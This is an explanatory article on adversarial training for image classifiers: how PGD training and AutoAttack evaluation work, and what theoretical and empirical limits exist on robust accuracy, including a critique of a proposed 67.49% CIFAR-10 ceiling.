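# The limits of adversarial training against adversarial examples

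## What adversarial training does, and what an upper bound on it could mean

Adversarial training is a method for making machine-learning models harder to fool. An algorithm makes small changes to training inputs, chosen to increase the current model's error as much as possible, and the model then learns to label the changed inputs correctly. The method responds to a weakness that researchers found in 2013 in neural networks that classify images. A change too small for a person to notice can make an otherwise accurate network misclassify a photograph, often with high confidence. An adversarial example is an input changed slightly and on purpose so that a model gets it wrong.

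Many proposed defences against adversarial examples failed as soon as someone tried a stronger attack. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists adversarial training in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning as one of three classes of defence that have proved resilient. The others are randomized smoothing, which takes a model's most common answer over many noisy copies of an input, and formal verification, which means trying to prove that a model's output cannot change. According to NIST, adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered data, and it takes a lot of computation. The March 2025 taxonomy is still the latest final edition, but a draft of the next one, *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2026), came out on 9 November 2026 and is open for comment until 18 December. NIST (2026) says the draft focuses on attacks on agentic systems,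 meaning AI systems that act with some autonomy, and on mitigations for them.

Adversarial training makes image classifiers more robust, but they still get many attacked inputs wrong. People sometimes call this shortfall an "upper bound" on adversarial training. The term can refer to at least five different claims, not a single theorem, and evidence for one claim often doesn't support another. Telling them apart requires some understanding of how adversarial training works.

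### How large a small change is

Anyone who trains or tests a model against slightly changed images must first define "slightly" with a number. A computer stores an image as a list of numbers, and a norm measures the size of a change to the whole list as a single number. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any one number in the list. The $\ell_2$ norm is the straight-line distance between the original list and the changed one, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest norm that an attacker's change may have.

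Most experiments in this field use CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of robust models, sets the CIFAR-10 budget at 8/255 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm and 0.5 in the $\ell_2$ norm, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. The first budget lets an attacker shift every value in the image by up to 8 steps on the usual 0-to-255 scale. The second lets an attacker shift only one value by half its range, or all of them by a little over 2 steps. Each budget allows changes that the other forbids, so a robustness figure means little without its norm and budget.

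The norm and budget are part of a threat model, which specifies what changes an attacker may make and what the attacker knows. RobustBench assumes a "white-box" attacker, who knows everything about the model, including its weights. It also assumes that the budget is too small for any allowed change to change the true label, so a photograph of a cat is still a photograph of a cat.

### Why small changes add up

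*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave the explanation of adversarial examples that most introductions still start from. A linear model, the simplest kind of classifier, multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and decides by whether the total is above or below zero. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 inputs. Suppose that every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, with some of each, and that an attacker can change each input by at most 8/255, or about 0.031.

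An attacker who knows the weights wants to lower the score. The best move is to reduce every input with a positive weight by the full budget and raise every input with a negative weight by the same amount. Each input then contributes a shift of 0.031 × 0.01, which is tiny, but all 3,072 shifts point the same way:

$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \tfrac{8}{255} \times 0.01 \times 3072 \approx 0.96.$$

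An image with a score of +0.5 would end up at about −0.46, on the wrong side of the line.

Now change every input by the same amount but choose each sign by tossing a coin. Most of the shifts cancel, and what is left over typically has size

$$\tfrac{8}{255} \times 0.01 \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 0.017.$$

The two perturbations have the same $\ell_\infty$ norm and may look equally faint to a person, but the worst-case one moves the score 55 times as far as the random one. For weights of a fixed size, this gap widens as the number of inputs $n$ grows, because the worst-case change in the score is proportional to $n$ and the random change only to $\sqrt{n}$.

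The same calculation explains why training on noisy images is a poor substitute for adversarial training. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the two on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with a budget of 0.25. An ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of the adversarial examples. Networks trained with random noise of the same maximum size misclassified 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise. An adversarially trained network misclassified 17.9%.

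The linear explanation only partly fits real networks. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly around a given input. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) checked this by computing exactly where a network's output stops being linear along a chosen line. The network was markedly less linear along the adversarial direction than along random directions, which contradicts the assumption. The arithmetic above still shows that linearity and many inputs are enough to produce adversarial examples, but not that they are the cause in any particular deep network.

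### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small, where the loss is a number that grows as the model's answers get worse. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside that objective:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big].$$

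Here θ stands for the model's weights, $x$ for an input, $y$ for its correct label, δ for the perturbation and $L$ for the loss. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the allowed perturbation that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is the defender's problem of finding weights that keep the loss low even under that perturbation.

For a linear model, the inner problem has the exact solution derived above. A deep network has no such formula, so the attacker has to search. The simplest search is the fast gradient sign method, introduced by Goodfellow and colleagues. In one step, it moves each input coordinate by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss. Mądry and colleagues found that one step is not enough at larger budgets. Networks trained on these perturbations learned to resist the narrow set of examples that the method produces, but had no resistance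 to an attack that took more steps. This casts some doubt on the 17.9% figure too, since the test used the same one-step attack as the training.

The more patient attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD, and it is still the core of most adversarial training. With the settings that Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 (a budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, and seven steps of size 2), one round goes like this:

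1. Start at random. Add to each colour value of a training image a random amount between −8 and +8.
2. Take a gradient sign step. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, keep only its sign for each value, and move each value by 2 in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Project. Put any value that has strayed more than 8 from the original back at the edge of the permitted range.
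4. Repeat the step and the projection until there have been seven of each.
5. Update the weights. Compute the loss on the perturbed image with its correct label, and adjust the weights to lower it.

In symbols, steps 2 and 3 are

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big),$$

where α is the step size and Π the projection. Consider one colour value of 100, which may end up anywhere between 92 and 108. If the random start puts it at 105 and the gradient keeps pointing upwards, it goes to 107, then to 109, and the projection brings it back to 108. Meanwhile 3,071 other values are making similar moves, and the gradient changes as they do. Then the weights change, and the next time this image comes up the attack begins again from a new random start against a slightly different model.

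This could go wrong in two places, the search and the weight update. PGD might get stuck on a perturbation that raises the loss much less than another would. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times around each of several images and found many separate peaks in the loss, all of nearly the same height. From this they conjectured that an attack using only gradients would rarely find a perturbation with much higher loss than PGD does, though they allowed that isolated higher peaks could exist. The weight update treats the perturbation as fixed, even though changing the weights would change the best attack. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the loss is smooth and the search has found the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for a real network, but in practice the adversarial loss still fell steadily.

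### Measuring what the training has achieved

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. Having to cover every perturbation makes the exact figure hard to compute. Croce and colleagues note that the computation is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, which means that no known method does it efficiently in general. Researchers therefore attack the model and count the test inputs on which the attack fails.

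Accuracy measured by attacking a model is an upper bound on its robust accuracy. A successful attack shows that the model is vulnerable on that input, but a failed attack may mean either that the model is robust there or that the attacker didn't search hard enough. For example, the same CIFAR-10 network, trained by Mądry and colleagues, scored 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. Certified accuracy, the share of inputs on which someone can prove that no allowed perturbation works, is a lower bound on robust accuracy, and often a very loose one.

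Attacks can fall short even when the optimisation goes well. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) points out that they maximise the loss, which is a stand-in for misclassification. Suppose a two-class model gives the correct class a probability of 0.90 and a perturbation lowers this to 0.55. Cross-entropy, the usual loss, has risen more than fivefold, but the answer is still right. On another input, a perturbation that raised the loss by less might have changed the answer.

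A cruder problem is that a defence can break the attack without making the model any safer. If a model's raw scores are all multiplied by a large constant, its decisions stay exactly the same, but its confidence gets so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. PGD then has nothing to follow. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, demonstrated this on a published CIFAR-10 defence, where simply dividing the scores by a constant gave a much more accurate reading. Their remedy, AutoAttack, is a fixed sequence of four attacks with nothing for the tester to tune:

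- a version of PGD on the cross-entropy loss that halves its own step size when progress stalls;
- the same search with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores, aimed in turn at nine wrong classes;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer;
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and only queries the model, up to 5,000 times per image.

AutoAttack runs several attacks in sequence, each only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. Croce and Hein applied it to more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the difference was more than 10 percentage points.

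AutoAttack is now the standard test, but Croce and Hein proposed it as a minimum test, and the accuracy it measures is still an upper estimate of a model's robustness. RobustBench excludes models that are likely to make AutoAttack unreliable, such as those with random components or zero gradients, and it welcomes results from adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defence. This affects any argument from measured scores to a limit on adversarial training, because a low score under a strong attack shows a real weakness, but a high score may fall under a later attack.

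### An upper bound of a different kind

In the literature on adversarial training, "upper bound" usually means a bound on a model's worst-case loss, not a limit on what adversarial training can achieve. The inner maximum has no exact formula for a deep network, so some methods train the model to minimize an expression that is never below the true worst-case loss. A small value of this expression proves that the worst-case loss is small too.

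Bertsimas, Boix and colleagues (2021) develop methods of this type in *Robust Upper Bounds for Adversarial Training*. The slack comes from a step that allows the attacker a separate worst-case perturbation for each wrong class, although a real attacker has to pick a single perturbation. The resulting loss is therefore at least as high as the real one. Their provable version covers perturbations measured by the $\ell_1$ norm, the sum of the absolute changes. A second, simpler version approximates the bound without proof.

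Work on adversarial training has long used "upper bound" to mean a bound on a loss, and still does. Goodfellow and colleagues described adversarial training as minimising an upper bound on the expected loss under random noise, and *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) uses the term in the same sense in its title. Tao, Feng and colleagues show in *Better Safe Than Sorry* that the adversarial loss on tampered training data is an upper bound on the ordinary loss on clean data. Training tries to lower these bounds, which do not limit how high robust accuracy can go.

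### Five claims about a limit

When people do mean a limit, they may mean any of these:

1. No classifier of any kind can do better on this data.
2. No learning method can produce a better classifier from this many examples.
3. A better classifier exists, but finding it or storing it costs more than anyone can pay.
4. Adversarial training, as people currently practise it, has stopped improving.
5. The protection covers only the perturbations used in training.

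The claim about every possible classifier is the strongest, and it is a claim about the data rather than about training. Let $f$ range over all classifiers, including ones that nobody could ever build, and take the lowest error that any of them achieves under attack:

$$R^*(\varepsilon) = \inf_f \Pr\big[\, f(x+\delta) \ne y \text{ for some } \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon \,\big].$$

This is the optimal robust loss, and subtracting it from one gives the ceiling on robust accuracy. Even if every image has an unambiguous label, the ceiling can fall below 100% when two images from different classes are so close that an attacker can turn both into the same picture. Mądry and colleagues mention the extreme case in which an attacker may change each value by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Every image can then become the same uniform grey, and no classifier can reliably recover its original label.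 At 8/255, it is much less obvious whether the ceiling is below 100%, and the answer depends on whether changes of that size really preserve the true labels.

Only mathematics can establish such an upper bound. Failed training runs can't rule out a perfect classifier that nobody has found. The bound would be refuted by a single classifier that provably beats it. Nobody knows the true distribution of photographs, so a calculation has to use either a simplified model of the data or a finite sample of it. Results of this type are often called lower bounds, as in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025), because a lower bound on the loss gives an upper bound on accuracy. Much of this work uses an equivalence between the adversarial training problem and optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another as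 efficiently as possible. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (2026) uses that equivalence to show that robust classifiers computed from samples converge to the best ones for the whole distribution.

The number of samples needed for convergence can impose a limit, which would recede with more data. To prove such a limit, a theorist has to show that every learning method, given $n$ examples, does badly on at least one distribution from some reasonable class. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) proves a result of this kind about how fast excess error, the gap between a learned classifier's error and the best possible error, can shrink as $n$ grows. For a certain range of attack sizes, a method that achieves the best possible rate for ordinary excess error across the whole class of distributions cannot also achieve the best possible rate for adversarial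 excess error. An experiment can give weaker evidence of a data limit by showing that robust accuracy keeps rising as the training set grows. That would mean the method in use is short of data, though another method might need less.

Adversarial training may fail to find a robust classifier even when one exists. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that a network with enough hidden units can represent practically any function, including a robust one, but that this doesn't guarantee training will find it. Mądry and colleagues found that very small networks that learned well from ordinary images gave the same answer to every input when trained against PGD. As the networks grew, the adversarial loss fell. This is probably because a boundary that keeps a fixed distance from every training point has to be more complicated than one that only passes between them.

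Showing that this is a limit requires a proof, either that any robust classifier for some task needs at least a certain number of parameters or that no efficient algorithm can find one. Experiments with larger networks show only that the smaller ones were too small. The distinction between this kind of limit and the claim about all classifiers still matters in current research. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) discusses whether robustness must reduce accuracy, and cites Nakkiran's proposal that the accuracy lost in robust training comes from using too simple a class of models rather than from an intrinsic fault of the method. If Nakkiran is right about a given dataset, a bigger model would recover the lost accuracy, but no model could if the optimal robust loss is the cause.

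A levelling-off in practice is the easiest of the five to observe and the easiest to overturn. The evidence is a series of scores over time, or over increasing amounts of data and computation, all under the same threat model and the same strong attack. If the attack varies, a rise may come from weaker testing and a plateau from better testing. Such a curve describes only the methods people have tried, and there are reasons to suspect those methods. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* argues that training on perturbations that maximise a stand-in for the error does not guarantee any gain in robustness. If that is what holds scores down, a different training objective could raise them. The same caution applies when the defender adds the perturbations. *Glaze* (2023), on a tool that alters artwork to stop image generators from copying an artist's style, reports that robust training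 weakened the alterations without removing their effect, but this result covers only the training methods tested.

Finally, a model could have perfect robust accuracy within its budget and still fail against everything outside it. Researchers can test for this limit on the scope of the protection by attacking a finished model with larger budgets, other norms, or changes that no norm describes well, such as rotations. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on MNIST with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.3 and then varied the attack. Its accuracy held up to 0.3 and dropped sharply shortly beyond that. The network seemed to keep quite good accuracy against $\ell_2$ perturbations, which it had never seen in training, even when the changes were large enough to confuse a person. This $\ell_2$ result comes from PGD, though, so it is an upper estimate of robust accuracy, and a different attack might have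 found failures that PGD missed.

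## The best accuracy any classifier could reach under attack

An upper bound on the accuracy of every possible classifier comes from pairs of images that an attacker can turn into the same picture. If one image shows a cat and the other a dog, any label a classifier gives the shared picture is wrong for at least one of them. More data or a larger network can't help, because the two attacked inputs are identical.

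Each such conflict forces at least one error, but counting conflicts would overestimate the number of errors, because one image may conflict with several others.

### Six points on a line

Consider a toy dataset in which each input is a single number. Class A consists of the points 0, 2 and 10, class B consists of 3, 5 and 20, and all six are equally common. The attacker can move a point by up to ε in either direction. Two points of different classes conflict if they are at most 2ε apart, because the attacker can then move either of them to the midpoint.

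With a budget of 1, only points 2 and 3 conflict, so every classifier gets at least one of the six points wrong under attack. The highest possible robust accuracy is therefore 5/6, or about 83%.

With a budget of 2, there are three conflicts: 0 with 3, 2 with 3, and 2 with 5. The 0–3 and 2–5 conflicts share no point, so each forces a separate error. Two errors are enough, because if the classifier gets 2 and 3 wrong, the other four points don't conflict with each other. The best possible accuracy is therefore 4/6, or about 67%. With a budget of 5, the pairs 0–3, 2–5 and 10–20 all conflict, which forces three errors and limits accuracy to 50%.

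Mathematicians call a set of conflicts with no shared points a matching. In a two-class problem with finitely many points, the number of forced errors equals the size of the largest matching. This follows from the König–Egerváry theorem in graph theory.

The best classifier under attack may not be the best one without an attacker. A classifier with perfect clean accuracy has to label 2 as A and 3 as B, so an attacker with a budget of 1 can make it misclassify both by moving 2 to 3 and 3 to 2. A classifier that moves its boundary from 2.5 to 3.5 gets 3 wrong even without an attack, but it can get the other five points right under any attack within that budget. In *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness*, Dohmatob (2020) warns against confusing the lowest possible error under attack with the error under attack of the classifier that is best without an attacker, which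 can be higher.

### The optimal transport theorem

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, extended this counting argument from finite sets of points to arbitrary distributions. Their optimal transport problem is to move one class onto the other at the lowest total cost. Moving a point of one class onto a point of the other costs 0 if an attacker could turn both into the same input, and 1 if not. Let $C(\varepsilon)$ be the lowest possible average cost. If the classes are equally common, the optimal robust loss is

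$$R^*(\varepsilon) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 - C(\varepsilon)\big).$$

On the six points with a budget of 1, the optimal plan moves 2 onto 3 at a cost of 0 and makes the other two moves at a cost of 1 each. The average cost is 2/3, so the optimal robust loss is 1/6, as before. The loss ranges from 0, when no points conflict and the average cost is 1, to 1/2, when the attacker can make the classes indistinguishable and the average cost is 0.

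The theorem holds under mild technical conditions, and it is exact, meaning that some classifier achieves this loss. The loss can be above zero even when some classifier has perfect accuracy on unaltered data, as in the six-point example. Many other theoretical results derive vulnerability to attack from errors that a classifier already makes on unaltered data, so they cannot establish vulnerability when there are no such errors.

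The optimal transport plan defines an attack. For each pair of points in the plan, if some input is within the attacker's reach from both, the attacker replaces both points with that input. This attack does not depend on the classifier, so the attacker can compute it before the defender trains one.

Dohmatob gives a second way to calculate the same cost. For any region, the difference is the share of class A inside it minus the share of class B that conflicts with some point in the region. The largest difference over all regions equals the transport cost. With a budget of 1 on the six points, the difference for a region that contains all of class A is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. Any transport plan gives a lower bound on the error of every classifier, and any region gives a classifier that achieves a particular error. If that error equals the lower bound, the plan and the region are both optimal.

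The rule that points conflict when they are at most 2ε apart assumes that a point always exists halfway between any two inputs. The rule would fail for an attacker who could use only whole numbers. With a budget ε of 1.5, such an attacker could move 2 up to 3 and 5 down to 4, but could not make them meet. Colour values between 0 and 1 satisfy the assumption if the attacker may use any fraction.

### How an attacker erases weak evidence

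Bhagoji and colleagues also calculated the best possible accuracy under attack for two Gaussian classes. Their result shows how a small perturbation can greatly reduce that accuracy. Suppose each input has 101 features, which are independent and have variance 1 within each class. In one class, the first feature has mean 2 and the other hundred have mean 0.3. In the other class, the means are −2 and −0.3. The first feature is strong evidence about the class. Each of the others is weak evidence, but together they are stronger evidence than the first.

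An attacker with an $\ell_\infty$ budget ε can shift every feature towards zero by up to ε. A feature whose mean is below the budget then has the same distribution in both classes and carries no information. Any other feature keeps a mean of $\mu_i - \varepsilon$. The best robust accuracy is $\Phi(\alpha)$, where

$$\alpha = \sqrt{\sum_i \big(\mu_i - \min(\mu_i, \varepsilon)\big)^2}$$

and $\Phi(\alpha)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below α.

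| Budget | Strong feature's mean after the attack | Each weak feature's mean after the attack | α | Best robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 3.61 | 99.98% |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.2 | 2.76 | 99.7% |
| 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.1 | 2.06 | 98.0% |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 0 | 1.70 | 95.5% |
| 0.4 | 1.6 | 0 | 1.60 | 94.5% |

The error grows from about 1 in 6,400 to about 1 in 22 as the budget rises to 0.3. After that, only the strong feature is left to attack, and raising the budget to 0.4 lowers accuracy by about 1 percentage point, compared with 2.5 points for the previous increase.

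The proof has two parts. If the attacker shifts both classes as described, the result is an ordinary classification problem whose best accuracy is known to be $\Phi(\alpha)$, so no classifier can exceed that accuracy under attack. A linear classifier that ignores the erased features reaches exactly $\Phi(\alpha)$ against every allowed attack, so no such attack can lower the best achievable accuracy further.

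The classifier that is best without an attacker does much worse under attack, because it weights each feature by its mean and so relies on a hundred features that the attacker controls. At a budget of 0.3, its robust accuracy is only about 82.7%. The robust classifier has lower clean accuracy, 97.7% instead of 99.98%. This tradeoff arises because the $\ell_\infty$ norm doesn't match the shape of the data's bell curves. Bhagoji and colleagues show that if the attacker's norm does match that shape, which here means the $\ell_2$ norm, the same classifier is best at every budget.

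### Two classes of real images

To apply the theorem to a dataset, one measures the distance between every image of one class and every image of the other, marks the pairs at most 2ε apart, and finds the largest matching with a standard algorithm. Bhagoji and colleagues did this for pairs of classes from MNIST, CIFAR-10 (cats and horses) and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. They used 2,000 training images from each class.

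In the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the classes were so far apart that the bound gave very little information. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the lowest error any classifier could reach was almost always zero until the budget reached 0.5, where an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. The main experiments therefore used $\ell_2$ budgets.

Bhagoji and colleagues then adversarially trained networks and attacked them with PGD on the same data. The networks made more errors than the best possible classifier would, and the gap grew with the attack budget, especially on CIFAR-10, where training on cats and horses no longer converged beyond an $\ell_2$ budget of 1.5. Yet reducing the best possible classifier to guessing takes a much larger budget on CIFAR-10 than on the other two datasets, so by this measure its classes are the best separated.

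### More than two classes

With three or more classes, looking at pairs of images is no longer enough. For example, three images, one from each of three classes, might lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 2. With an $\ell_2$ budget of 1, an attacker can move any two of them to the midpoint between them, but cannot move all three to the same point. That would take a budget of about 1.155, the distance from each corner to the centre.

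At a budget of 1, a classifier can choose at random between the two possible classes at each meeting point. Each image then has a 1/2 chance of a correct answer, provided that the attacker can't predict the random choices. At 1.155, a single input could have come from any of the three images, so their chances of a correct answer add up to at most 1 and the best possible average falls to 1/3. A classifier that always gives the same answer to the same input can protect only one of the three images, even at a budget of 1. Randomness therefore helps here, though it gives no such advantage with two classes.

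Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification...*, record all of these relationships in a conflict hypergraph. An ordinary graph links points in pairs, while a hypergraph can link any number of them. Here each point is an image, and a link joins any group of images from different classes that an attacker could turn into one and the same input. Let $p_v$ be the share of the dataset that image $v$ makes up, and let $q_v$ be the probability that a classifier labels it correctly under the worst allowed perturbation. The best robust accuracy is then

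$$\max_q \sum_v p_v q_v \quad \text{subject to} \quad q_v \ge 0 \;\text{ and }\; \sum_{v \in e} q_v \le 1 \text{ for every link } e.$$

Each single image also counts as a link, so no probability can exceed 1. This is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that can be solved efficiently. Any solution gives a classifier that achieves those probabilities.

Listing the links is the hard part. On CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_2$ budget of 4, the calculation took about three minutes with pairs alone and nearly three hours with groups of three. With groups of four, it had not finished after a day. Leaving out larger groups still gives a valid lower bound on the optimal loss, and in practice including them hardly changed the bound. At a budget of 3, for example, Dai and colleagues found 3 million groups of three and 10 million groups of four on CIFAR-10, but including them did not change the result.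 They also calculated an upper bound, which nearly matched the lower bound at small budgets.

They compared the optimum with networks trained by TRADES, a form of adversarial training that balances clean accuracy against stability under attack. The task was to tell apart the planes, birds and ships in CIFAR-10, with 1,000 training images per class. At an attack budget where the optimal error rate was near 0, the error rate of the TRADES networks did not fall much below 60%. Random guessing would get 67% wrong. The test used the training images, so the difficulty of generalising to new images cannot explain the gap.

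However, these budgets are large. For example, the smallest budget in the comparison of network sizes was 1, twice the usual $\ell_2$ budget on CIFAR-10. The result proves that adversarial training can fail badly even when a robust classifier exists, but the size of the gap does not apply to standard benchmarks.

The theorems above measure loss by counting errors, but networks are usually trained to minimise cross-entropy, which also depends on how confident the network is in a wrong answer. A newer paper, *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions*, extends the method to cross-entropy and several other losses. For cross-entropy with a fixed budget, the constraints stay the same, and the objective becomes minimising the average of $-\log q_v$.

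On the six points with a budget of 1, the best solution gives points 2 and 3 a probability of 1/2 each. The lowest possible cross-entropy is then $2 \log 2 / 6 \approx 0.23$. The bound based on counting errors, 1/6 or about 0.17, is also a valid lower bound on cross-entropy, but a looser one. The method has so far had only a small trial on real images, with 50 examples each of four MNIST digits. The solver did not always converge for cross-entropy at large $\ell_\infty$ budgets.

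### How far apart photographs are

CIFAR-10 requires no large calculation at the usual $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distance from each image to the nearest training image of a different class. They did this for MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and a subset of ImageNet (a large photograph collection).

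| Dataset | Smallest distance between two training images of different classes | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of a different class | Usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

Two images of different classes can conflict only if the distance between them is at most twice the attacker's budget. On the 0-to-255 scale, twice the budget is 16 steps, and any two CIFAR-10 training images of different classes differ by at least 54 steps in some colour value. No training images conflict, so the optimal robust loss on the training set is exactly zero. The SVHN and ImageNet figures leave out a handful of duplicates with contradictory labels and very noisy images.

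Yang and colleagues then proved that if the classes of a whole distribution are at least 2ε apart, a classifier that assigns each input to the nearest class has perfect accuracy under attack. An attacker can move an input at most ε away from its own class, which leaves it at least ε away from every other class. They conclude that robustness and accuracy do not inherently conflict on such data.

The proof requires knowing where every possible image of each class lies, and a training set contains only a few of them. A new photograph of a cat may well be closer to a training image of a dog than to any training image of a cat. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not prove that the whole distribution is separated this way, but they argue that close pairs of images from different classes must be rare, because none turned up in the test set.

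The absence of conflicts in a sample is weak evidence that a classifier could reach 100% accuracy under attack, because almost any two unrelated images are far apart in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. Suppose that all 3,072 values in an image are random numbers between 0 and 1, and that a coin toss decides its label. No classifier can be right more than half the time, even without an attacker. Two images with different labels conflict if an attacker could turn both into the same image, which at a budget of 8/255 requires all of their values to differ by at most 16/255. The chance of this is about 12% for one value and about $10^{-2811}$ for all of them. No sample that anyone could collect would contain a conflict, so the calculated ceiling would be 100% when the true one is 50%.

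Photographs are far more regular than noise, so the error need not be nearly as large. But it still tends to make the optimal loss look lower than it is for the whole distribution, because a calculation on a sample finds the classifier that best fits that sample. Dai and colleagues' figures fit this. For three MNIST digits at an $\ell_2$ budget of 3, the optimal loss rose from 8.8% with 1,000 training images per class to 11.0% with the full training set of about 6,000 per class, since more images create more chances of a conflict.

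A ceiling of 100% on a finite dataset therefore applies only to the images in that dataset. If a network fails to fit those images robustly, the cause is the network or its training, but even the best classifier might still fall well short of 100% under attack on new images.

### A proposed ceiling of 67.49%

Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, try to calculate the limit for the whole distribution and get a very different answer. The Bayes error is the lowest error any classifier can achieve without an attacker. It is above zero when some inputs could belong to more than one class, such as a blurred picture that might show a cat or the back of a dog. Zhang and Sun argue that requiring robustness increases this error. They calculate an upper limit of 67.49% on certified accuracy for CIFAR-10, and note that the best certified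 accuracy had risen only from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023.

The 67.49% figure is for an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 2/255, a quarter of the usual one. The paper describes it as a limit on certified accuracy, but the argument is about whether a robust classifier exists, not whether its robustness can be verified. If the argument were correct, the figure would also be a limit on true robust accuracy.

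The calculation goes as follows:

1. Estimate how each class is distributed, by placing a small hill of probability around each known image and adding the hills together.
2. Blur the result by spreading the probability at each point evenly over all the perturbations that the budget allows.
3. Assign each location to the class with the most blurred probability there.
4. Count as lost all blurred probability within ε of a boundary between classes. Elsewhere, count only the probability that belongs to the losing classes.

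The first step already introduces a lot of uncertainty. A few thousand images per class leave huge empty regions in a space of 3,072 dimensions, so the width of the hills largely determines how much the classes overlap. Exact calculations on the same images find no overlap, so the overlap in this estimate comes from how it fills in the gaps.

A more basic problem is that a real classifier can exceed the formula's ceiling. With the same six points and a budget of 1, blurring spreads point 2 evenly from 1 to 3 and point 3 evenly from 2 to 4, so the classes tie between 2 and 3. If the tie goes to class A, the boundary is at 3, and all blurred probability between 2 and 4 counts as lost. That is half of point 2's probability and all of point 3's, or 1/12 + 1/6 = 25%. The total is the same if the tie goes to class B. The formula therefore gives a ceiling of 75%, but the classifier with its boundary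 at 3.5 has a robust accuracy of 83%. Replacing each point with a very short interval, so that the data have a proper density, makes almost no difference.

The formula goes wrong because it uses the perturbation budget twice, while a real attacker can use it only once. Blurring already moves the data by up to ε, and the last step then requires the moved data to withstand another perturbation of up to ε.

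Zhang and Sun checked their ceilings against networks they had trained with a certified method, and the networks scored lower on all four datasets. On a two-dimensional toy dataset with a known distribution, the network reached 84.24% and the ceiling was 85.72%. This is a weak test, because a ceiling that is too low will pass it until someone trains a classifier good enough to exceed it.

Adversarially trained networks may already have exceeded the 2/255 ceiling on CIFAR-10. They have scored as high as 73.71% under attack at 8/255. An attacker with that budget can use any perturbation allowed at 2/255, so a valid ceiling at the smaller budget would also apply at the larger one. The score isn't a strict refutation, because the attacks used to measure it may have missed some adversarial examples. But for the ceiling to hold, they would have to have missed successful perturbations for more than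 6% of the test images. Given the six-point example, the ceiling is more likely to be wrong.

The three figures are compatible because they measure different things. The 100% is the best possible accuracy on a finite list of images, 67.49% is the best possible accuracy on a smoothed estimate of the distribution behind them, and 73.71% is the accuracy of a particular network on test images. Only the 67.49% is meant to limit how well any classifier could do on new photographs, and the formula behind it is unsound.

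### Whether overlap explains the shortfall

On training images, overlap between classes does not explain why adversarial training falls short. At 8/255, the CIFAR-10 training set has no such overlap. At larger $\ell_2$ budgets, where classes do overlap, Dai and colleagues removed the images that even the optimal classifier could not reliably get right and trained on the rest. If those images were the reason training fell short, removing them should have helped, but at a budget of 3 on CIFAR-10, the loss over the whole training set was 0.64 when training without them and 0.57 when training with them. Larger networks helped at a budget of 1 but made little difference at larger budgets.

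For new images, the case is less certain, because nobody knows the true distribution. Some CIFAR-10 photographs are ambiguous. Zhang and Sun point out that when people relabelled CIFAR-10 images, the labels for more than a third were not unanimous, but still estimate a Bayes error of at most 5.2%, far less than the 26% of images that the best networks get wrong under attack. For overlap to account for the rest, changes of up to 8/255 would have to make many otherwise clear photographs ambiguous, which would contradict the usual assumption that such changes leave the true label intact. If people can still recognise nearly all of the altered photographs, then human vision has high robust accuracy, and the best possible classifier must do at least as well.

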